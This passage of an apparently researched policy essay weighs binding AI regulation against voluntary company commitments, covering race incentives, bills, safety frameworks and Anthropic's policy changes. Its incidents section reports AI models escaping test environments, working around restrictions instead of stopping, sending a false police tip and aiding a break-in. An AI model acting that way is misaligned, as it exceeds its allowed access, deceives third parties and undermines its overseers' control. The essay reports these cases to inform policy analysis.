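| **A is careful** | 80, 80 | −10, 110 |
| **A rushes** | 110, −10 | 20, 20 |

If B is careful, A earns 110 by rushing and 80 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 20 by rushing and loses 10 by being careful. A does better by rushing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore rush and earn 20 each, although they would earn 80 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

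A promise to be careful doesn't solve the problem, since each company still gains $30 million by breaking it. A rule with an expected penalty above $30 million removes that gain, so both companies are careful, neither pays the penalty, and each earns $80 million. This explains how a profit-seeking company could sincerely ask for a law that restricts it.

The argument can fail in several ways. Let *m* be the profit that a company takes from a careful rival by rushing, *c* the cost of being careful, and *h* the expected loss that one company's rushing causes to each of them. A company rushes when

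m + c > h

In the example, 50 + 20 is more than 40. But if enough customers pay for safety, a company that rushes wins less business. Once *m* falls below 20, both companies are careful without any rule. This is more likely when customers bear the risk themselves.

The argument also assumes that the companies prefer mutual caution, which requires *c* to be less than 2*h*. Suppose outsiders bear nearly all the harm, and *h* is only 5. Each company then earns 90 if both rush and 80 if both are careful. Both now prefer racing to mutual caution, so they will probably lobby against a rule. The public may need the rule even more in this case, but the justification is now the harm to outsiders.

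A third possibility is that the companies compete year after year and can punish each other. If A rushes this year, B rushes in every later year, and A's extra 30 now costs it 60 a year from then on. Being careful pays as long as A values next year's profit at more than a third of this year's. But this works only if B notices that A has rushed, which is difficult when companies test their models in private. The threat is also weak if A expects one fast release to put it permanently ahead.

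Finally, the gain from rushing against a careful rival may be small even when being careful alone is ruinous. Suppose a company that rushes wins only 15 from a careful rival, while the rival still loses 50 because it must cut its prices. Rushing against a careful rival now earns 75, less than the 80 each company earns when both are careful. Each will stay careful as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so a published audit could be enough without any penalty. Whether AI needs binding rules or only trustworthy audits depends partly on which of these two games the companies are playing.

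### What developers do when they are ahead

The evidence on this is mixed. Thomas cites Anthropic, which in 2026 dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company in the first table would give the same explanation. *The Perils of Self-Regulation*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, similarly argues that pressure for short-term profit outweighs the value of a good reputation, and that voluntary ethics programmes mostly insure that reputation.

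Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also push companies to be more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers, and its rivals then copy them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the formula, this recruiting advantage from being careful lowers *c*.

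Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its security and alignment. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect a company to be ruined by being careful when its rivals aren't. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to the chance of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. Still, the loss from being careful alone seems less certain than the first table assumes, at least for a leading company and a delay of six weeks.

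Even an effective race to the top leaves out any company that doesn't join, and the companies that volunteer for monitoring are probably the ones that need it least. Amodei warns that a single careless company could endanger the public even if all the others operate safely (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). For the same reason, Schiff argues that the law must require every AI company to accept independent monitors (2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

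### A developer's proposal

The essay that Amodei published on 30 November 2026 outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Stanton and Parekh describe its five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a frontier model's risks whenever it started to train the model or use it internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed private testers would check every frontier model for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could even stop a company from training a model or using it internally.
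- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
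- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model above a given level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

This goes far beyond the White House accord, under which no one outside the company can stop anything. In the running example, an embedded evaluator could see the 3 failures in 100 before the developer decided what to tell the public, and the government could hold back the model until the developer fixed it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. He opposes a general halt to AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

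Anthropic has adopted its own speed limit, but it lasts only 14 days, compared with the proposed 60 to 90. This gap fits the competition argument, since a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals must wait too. Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could also drop them.

Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and say they want to regulate AI. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto any such law. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which would require many Republican votes.

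### What the laws and bills require

Europe and three American states have already passed laws for frontier developers, and members of Congress have three main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the federal proposals.

| Law or bill | What it requires | Who checks | Maximum penalty or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (in force) | Technical documentation and a copyright policy for general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test a model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
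| **California, SB 53** (in force) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency services office receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Much the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the financial services department, and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
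| **Illinois, SB 315** (from January 2027) | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Independent auditors and the state | Civil penalties |
| **FRONTIER Act** (revised federal bill) | Evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with no binding safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
| **MONITOR Act** (federal bill) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | The government can refuse approval |
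| **SAFE AI Act** (federal discussion draft) | Meet safety standards that the government sets, and obey any limits on the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government can block a release. Developers are also liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties |

The state laws mostly make voluntary commitments binding. California's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. But the developer chooses the limits. If it commits to releasing a model only when fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for attack code succeed, releasing one for which 3 in 100 succeed is a violation. If it commits only to having senior staff review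 the test results, the same release could be legal.

California also defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Stealing one hospital's records would probably fall well below that threshold.

New York nearly enacted a stricter law than California's. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, which brought the final law much closer to California's.

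Illinois's yearly audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for any state, will make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own framework, but they won't by themselves strengthen a weak one.

By the standard of *Against AI Half Measures*, these state laws are mainly transparency measures, even though they are binding. Their penalties are also small. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of that revenue, while the European maximum is $600 million. In the payoff table, where a company gains $30 million by rushing, California would have to prove more than 30 separate violations for fines alone to exceed the gain.

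The EU AI Act falls between the state laws and the strictest federal bills. It sets a broad outside standard by requiring developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Many developers show compliance through a code of practice under which each company writes its own framework and decides which risks are acceptable. But the AI Office can find that a company has done too little, and the Commission can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

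All three federal proposals would let the government block a dangerous model, but they differ in how it would decide. The original FRONTIER Act, which Republican and Democratic members of Congress introduced in July 2026, relied on risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version adds no binding safety standards. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

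The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would have the government set binding safety standards and do the testing. It could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep humans involved in AI research, which is close to what Amodei proposes. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, proposed it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline in November. Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it became law.

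### Capture by the largest firms

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator or the rules that they serve the industry instead of the public. Captured rules can be too weak, or they can be strict in ways that hurt rivals more than the company that asked for them.

Critics have accused Anthropic of both. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but objects that Anthropic is winning that race and should not set its pace. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that keep it there.

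The charge of weakness has better evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it included civil penalties for false statements, government authority to block risky models, and a system for assigning evaluators so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Six weeks later Amodei was calling for the power to block even internal training, so lawmakers who relied on Anthropic for their text would have got quite different laws depending on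 the month.

Defenders of binding rules reply that companies have even more influence over a voluntary standard, because they write it and can stop following it. Congress can also take advice from a company without letting it draft the bill, and the three federal proposals suggest that members are willing to go beyond Anthropic's draft. This only partly answers the objection, because an agency that depends on a few developers for its expertise could still come to see the risks as they do, and New York's amendments show how much a bill can lose before it takes effect.

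It helps to ask which companies each provision would burden most. A waiting period would hold back the leading company first, and its rivals could catch up in that time unless they also had to wait. Anthropic could afford an expensive licence more easily than a new competitor could, so lawmakers have more reason to be suspicious if Anthropic asks them to require one.

### Standards that come too early

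Mueller and Yoo's worry that early laws lock in the wrong standard applies to some of these proposals. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, concedes that the right policies used to be hard to design, because AI's most serious effects had not yet appeared and nobody knew what form they would take. Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore concentrated on laws that gave the public more information, but he now thinks those laws are not enough.

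The science of testing may still lag behind the legislation. In 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that calls for evaluations of severe risks and for transparency reports that readers can compare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these duties have to be met in sequence and that the blueprint leaves out their prerequisites. For example, two companies' reports on cyber misuse can be compared only if there is already agreement on which requests to test and what counts as a success.

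One reply is to regulate fewer risks. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* would limit standards at first to cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control, because rules should cover serious risks that people can clearly define and measure. This approach works fairly well for attack code but less well for loss of control, since a test may not show how a model would behave outside the test.

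Another reply is that a government can block an obviously dangerous model before it has a precise standard for other models. If a model helps testers break into nine hospitals out of ten, officials can block it without knowing whether the right limit is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. But the less precise the standard, the more the decision depends on the judgement of whoever is in office. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that rules based on subjective risk assessments are less robust to a malicious or incompetent government. A power to block is therefore safer if companies can demand reasons and appeal to a court.

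### The cost to small firms

A duty that costs $5 million a year would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 1 per cent of that revenue, and a company with $10 million half of it. Lawmakers have mostly used thresholds to answer the objection that rules burden small companies more. California and New York apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier.

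Start-ups say these exemptions do not free them from the burden, according to an essay in Lawfare. A small company that builds a product on a large developer's model may have to accept new contract terms that pass on some of the duties. It may also have to hire lawyers to confirm that it is exempt. The essay sensibly recommends looking at what companies experience rather than at the text of a particular bill.

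The thresholds also reduce safety. A small developer can train a dangerous model, particularly as the necessary computing gets cheaper, and the start-up worth $1 billion in the earlier example had little to lose from a lawsuit. A revenue threshold therefore exempts the companies that liability deters least. A threshold based on what a model can do would close this gap, but someone would have to test small companies' models to find out which ones crossed it.

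### Development abroad

If one country restricts AI, companies might move abroad or fall behind foreign rivals. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, points out that researchers publish the knowledge needed to build AI and that anyone can buy computing power, so no country alone can decide which capabilities will exist. He considers rules on how people use AI more feasible than rules on how companies develop it.

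The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Singapore would still have to comply or give up its European customers, so a rule on release gives companies little reason to move. Companies can more easily escape rules on training and internal use, like Amodei's speed limit, by moving. Those rules also do nothing to slow a foreign company that never sells in the country that made them.

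The main concern is losing the lead to China. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If a company built two much more capable models a year and waited 75 days after each, it would wait 150 days a year, enough to use up a six-month lead in about 15 months if Chinese developers did not slow down. The company would lose at most 150 days a year, because staff could continue their research during the wait and use older models to help.

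Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and improving security to prevent theft of American models. The AI Futures Project also thinks domestic limits are valuable despite Chinese competition, but recommends moving to international limits as early as possible.

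## Do companies keep promises that no one enforces?

AI companies have made detailed public promises about safety since 2023, long enough to leave a record. They mostly keep the promises that require little of them or help sell a product. They do worse on promises that require more, and several companies have rewritten their most demanding ones before having to act on them.

### The White House promises of 2023

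Wang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept their commitments to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its models. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

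A company earned a point only if what it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
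| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share safety information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Two covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
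| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Secure model weights | 17% | Eleven scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards, so the lowest score is on one of the more serious risks. (The paper's results section gives 23 per cent instead of 17. The difference is Palantir, which gets zero in the introduction and full marks in the detailed scores.)

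Companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. Describing what a model can do, for example, also advertises it. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Giving the government private information about a model's dangers is more awkward, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had agreed to do it.

Every question counts equally, so a company can score well while failing on something important. OpenAI ranked first but got no point for empowering its trust and safety teams. In July 2023, the month it signed, it also promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received its share. The promise was specific and expensive, but outsiders couldn't check whether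 OpenAI had kept it until staff talked to a journalist.

### When a zero means silence

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that the company kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required a company to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on all of them.

How much a zero tells us depends on how likely a company would be to publicise the work if it had done it. Suppose half of all companies have a programme to catch insiders, and only a fifth of those mention it in public. A silent company then still has a fairly good chance of having one:

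(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent

So a company's silence lowers the estimated chance that it has such a programme only from 50 per cent to 44. If nine-tenths of the companies with a programme mentioned it, silence would lower the estimate to 9 per cent. These figures are invented, but security is probably closer to the first case, because describing a company's defences may help a thief. Red-teaming is probably closer to the second, because companies like to advertise it. The 35 per cent for red-teaming may therefore be more worrying than the 17 per cent for security.

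The need for secrecy doesn't justify all of the companies' silence on security, though. Each of the three points for securing model weights went to at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone break in.

Some points are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

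### What companies would have done anyway

Even when a company did what it promised, the promise may not be the reason. In April 2023, three months before it signed the commitments, OpenAI launched a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. Wang and colleagues looked for actions taken since the start of 2023, and they didn't score any company that had never signed.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The difference should not be attributed to the two extra months that group had been committed.

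To measure what the pledge achieved, researchers would need scores from before the signing or from similar companies that didn't sign. Such companies are nearly impossible to find in AI because almost every leading American developer signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after a pledge, explaining what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it without the pledge. These reports would help, but the companies would be judging their own motives.

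### Ethics guidelines and the developers who read them

Before AI companies made pledges to governments, many of them published ethics guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 such documents from companies, governments and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and fairness in 68, and avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were also common. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed widely on what the principles meant and how to put them into practice.

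The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that this agreement is shallower than it looks. The guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, but medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty to pursue it. Their profession's long history shows what good conduct looks like. They have methods for turning principles into decisions about treatment. A doctor who behaves badly can face a lawsuit or lose the right to practise. An engineer who believes in "avoiding harm" still doesn't know whether a model that writes working attack code in 3 attempts out of 100 is safe enough to release, and no professional body can bar the engineer from practising for getting it wrong.

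*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether a code of ethics changes what developers decide. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical problem, and asked what they would do. One group received the code of the ACM, the main American association for computing professionals, with instructions to consider it, while a control group did not receive the code. The two groups' answers showed "no significant difference", Murphy-Hill said in the university's announcement (NC State, 2018).

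The experiment is fairly small, with about 84 people in each group. A comparison on a single yes-or-no scenario would reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a code that changed the minds of 5 developers in 100. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and reading a code once is different from working for years at a company that takes it seriously. Still, nobody had to give up a bonus or delay a product to answer ethically, which made it easier for the code to influence their answers.

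The study also found that participants who knew of a news story about a similar case were less likely to say they would behave that way themselves, according to a summary by It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research. The sample was very small, and people who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with. But the result fits the idea that scandals affect developers more than principles do.

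### What Responsible Care did to pollution

Looking only at the companies that made a promise can be misleading, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows. The industry's main American trade association required its members to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. King and Lenox found that members lagged behind non-members, and at that time the association had never expelled anyone for ignoring the codes.

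King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect because a 1986 law, passed after the Bhopal disaster, required American plants to report their toxic releases to a public register. They used about ten years of these reports, from members and non-members, and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and industry. Pollution was falling across the industry, so a study of members alone might have made the programme look successful.

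Membership wasn't random, which makes the cause harder to establish. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to join, and they may have had older plants that were harder to clean up. Some may have joined to improve their reputations. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and reached a harsher conclusion than earlier work. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

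Critics of half measures argue that a promise can make things worse if it relieves pressure that would otherwise have led to improvement. The nuclear industry's self-regulation through INPO worked better than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, but inspectors visited every nuclear plant and a regulator could close it. Responsible Care is much more like the White House AI commitments. Its trade association eventually required members to get outside certification.

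AI has no equivalent of the toxic release register. Nobody outside the companies has ten years of comparable figures on how often each developer's models help with attacks or escape from tests. If the signatories of a pledge improved more slowly than they would have without it, no one could currently show it.

### The promise to publish a safety framework

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments by AI companies at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first 16 signatories, which included Google, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more companies signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not reduce the risk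 enough, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to set their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

A promise to publish a document by a certain date is easy to check. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and six had published nothing. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in summer 2026.

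Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. This timing is some of the better evidence that a voluntary promise can change behaviour. The companies might have written something eventually, but the rush is hard to explain without the summit deadline. Ministers and journalists would also be there to ask about the frameworks, so someone was more likely to notice a breach.

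Frameworks are easy to write, however, and many had little substance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. AI companies have had much less time than airlines to develop such practices, which partly explains the low scores. But a company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

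The wording of the promises is a more serious problem for anyone checking them. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. If a framework rules out "severe" risk without saying what counts as severe, nobody can prove that the company broke its promise. Most of the companies also wrote that they "may" take important steps such as pausing development. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. By then, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised outside reviews. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic's review covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether the results were safe.

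Some frameworks became weaker within months. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. In the August version, it said it "may" do so, and it dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how much risk a release would add to what competitors' models already posed.

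A clause like Google DeepMind's makes some sense, since withholding a model does little good if a rival already sells one just as dangerous. But suppose three developers each promise that no more than 1 in 1,000 requests for attack code will succeed, unless a competitor does worse. If one of them releases a model with a rate of 10 in 1,000, the other two can do the same without breaking their promises. The safety of all three therefore depends on the least careful competitor, which may never have made a promise.

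### The AI Safety Index

The broadest recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

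These grades measure how safe the experts think a company's practices are, not whether it kept its promises. DeepSeek did badly although it had not signed the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic did well in a year when it withdrew a major commitment. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. It couldn't verify what companies said about themselves and had to assume that official reports were true.

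The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, which readers can check against the companies' own documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative in place. California's law and the EU's were in force by then, but California's holds a large developer to its own published framework, so the state can't enforce a promise to pause once the company deletes it from that framework.

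### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

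In May 2025, Anthropic met one of these conditions when it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic training to make biological or chemical weapons. It switched on the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A research version had added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. Anthropic (2026) says it developed these methods to comply with its policy.

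Anthropic's activation of its safeguards is probably the best example of a frontier developer keeping a costly promise that no law required. It counts against the strong claim that only enforceable law works. The example is imperfect, though, because Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable, and eight days before activating the safeguards it narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered insiders with sophisticated ways of stealing a model.

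The next levels looked much more expensive. Anthropic had left them largely undefined, and in February 2026 it rewrote the policy before reaching them.

| | Before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Do not train or deploy the model | No promise to pause, but Anthropic must publish its reasons for going ahead |
| Security against thieves backed by a state | A requirement for Anthropic at a higher level of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
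| Plans for stronger safeguards | Standards for future levels, most of them undefined | A public list of goals, on which Anthropic grades its own progress |
| Reports on risk | Reports on particular models | A report on all public models, and some internal ones, every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) now lists recommendations for the whole industry, but says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's main reason is that a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen".

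Another reason is that the tests gave unclear answers. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and rivals into acting. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results didn't prove that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also blamed Washington's turn towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

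Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent protection. Many people nevertheless believed the old promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept.

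They also see drawbacks in the change. A company that paused would send governments a much stronger signal than one that publishes a worrying report and releases the model anyway. Other developers copied Anthropic's first policy and might copy the retreat without adopting the new reports. The new system also relies heavily on Anthropic's account of itself and requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. However, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any competitor that develops better ones at a similar cost. That clause pushes standards towards those of the most careful company, whereas Google DeepMind's can let standards slip when a competitor is less careful.

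The argument for honesty is good, but it also supports much of the case against voluntary commitments. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before any model had forced it to choose whether to keep it, so it didn't break the promise. But it could see that choice coming, and it explained that no single company could be expected to keep such a promise. If that is true of Anthropic, which leads the safety rankings, it is probably true of its rivals too. The policy has kept changing, and by July it had reached Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

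### The incidents of summer and autumn 2026

Companies must also decide whether to tell anyone when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have for years published reports on hackers and propagandists who misuse their models. Those reports are useful, but they pose little risk to the companies because they show them catching other people's misconduct. In 2026, companies had to decide what to say about harm that their own tests had caused.

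OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic disclosed its four cases of Claude models getting out of a test environment. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described more incidents, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

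In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The Philadelphia case is better evidence of candour than the Hugging Face one. Hugging Face already knew of the attack, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep it quiet. In the Philadelphia case, a single spam message to a police website would probably never have been explained if Anthropic hadn't come forward. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although this makes them less realistic and no authority had ordered it to.

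State law might not have required the company to make that public disclosure. California and New York make large developers report "critical safety incidents", which they define in four ways. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A false tip that nobody acted on seems to fall outside all four.

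But outsiders could tell how long a company took, or what it left out, only from what the company chose to publish. Anthropic itself judged that its incidents had minimal impact. A few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes both companies, agreed in 2025 to share information with each other about threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says they have done so, but does not say which companies shared information or what they shared.

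The number of disclosed incidents is also a poor guide to which company is safer. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year, notices 8 and publishes them all, while another has 40, notices 4 and publishes 2. The first publishes four times as many incidents as the second, though it had only a quarter as many. If customers and journalists punish the first developer for its higher published number, it learns to look less carefully.

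Lawsuits can add to the pressure on companies to disclose less. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own admissions about losing control of its agents. The state has good reason to use them, but a lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to report less. A legal duty to report would weaken this incentive, because companies could also be penalized for failing to report.

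A reporting deadline would only partly fix the delays. Under both California's and New York's laws, the deadline doesn't start running until the company notices what its model did. To notice sooner in the Philadelphia case, Anthropic would have had to watch its tests more closely in July.

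## Can an outsider verify what an AI company claims?

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims in an afternoon, and others hardly at all, even if the company cooperates fully. Suppose the developer in the running example improves its safeguards and then makes three statements:

- **"Our model refused 997 of these 1,000 requests for attack code."** Anyone with the same requests and the same model can send them again and count.
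- **"Only 40 employees can copy the model's weights."** Nobody can confirm this by talking to the model. Someone has to read the access logs and question the staff.
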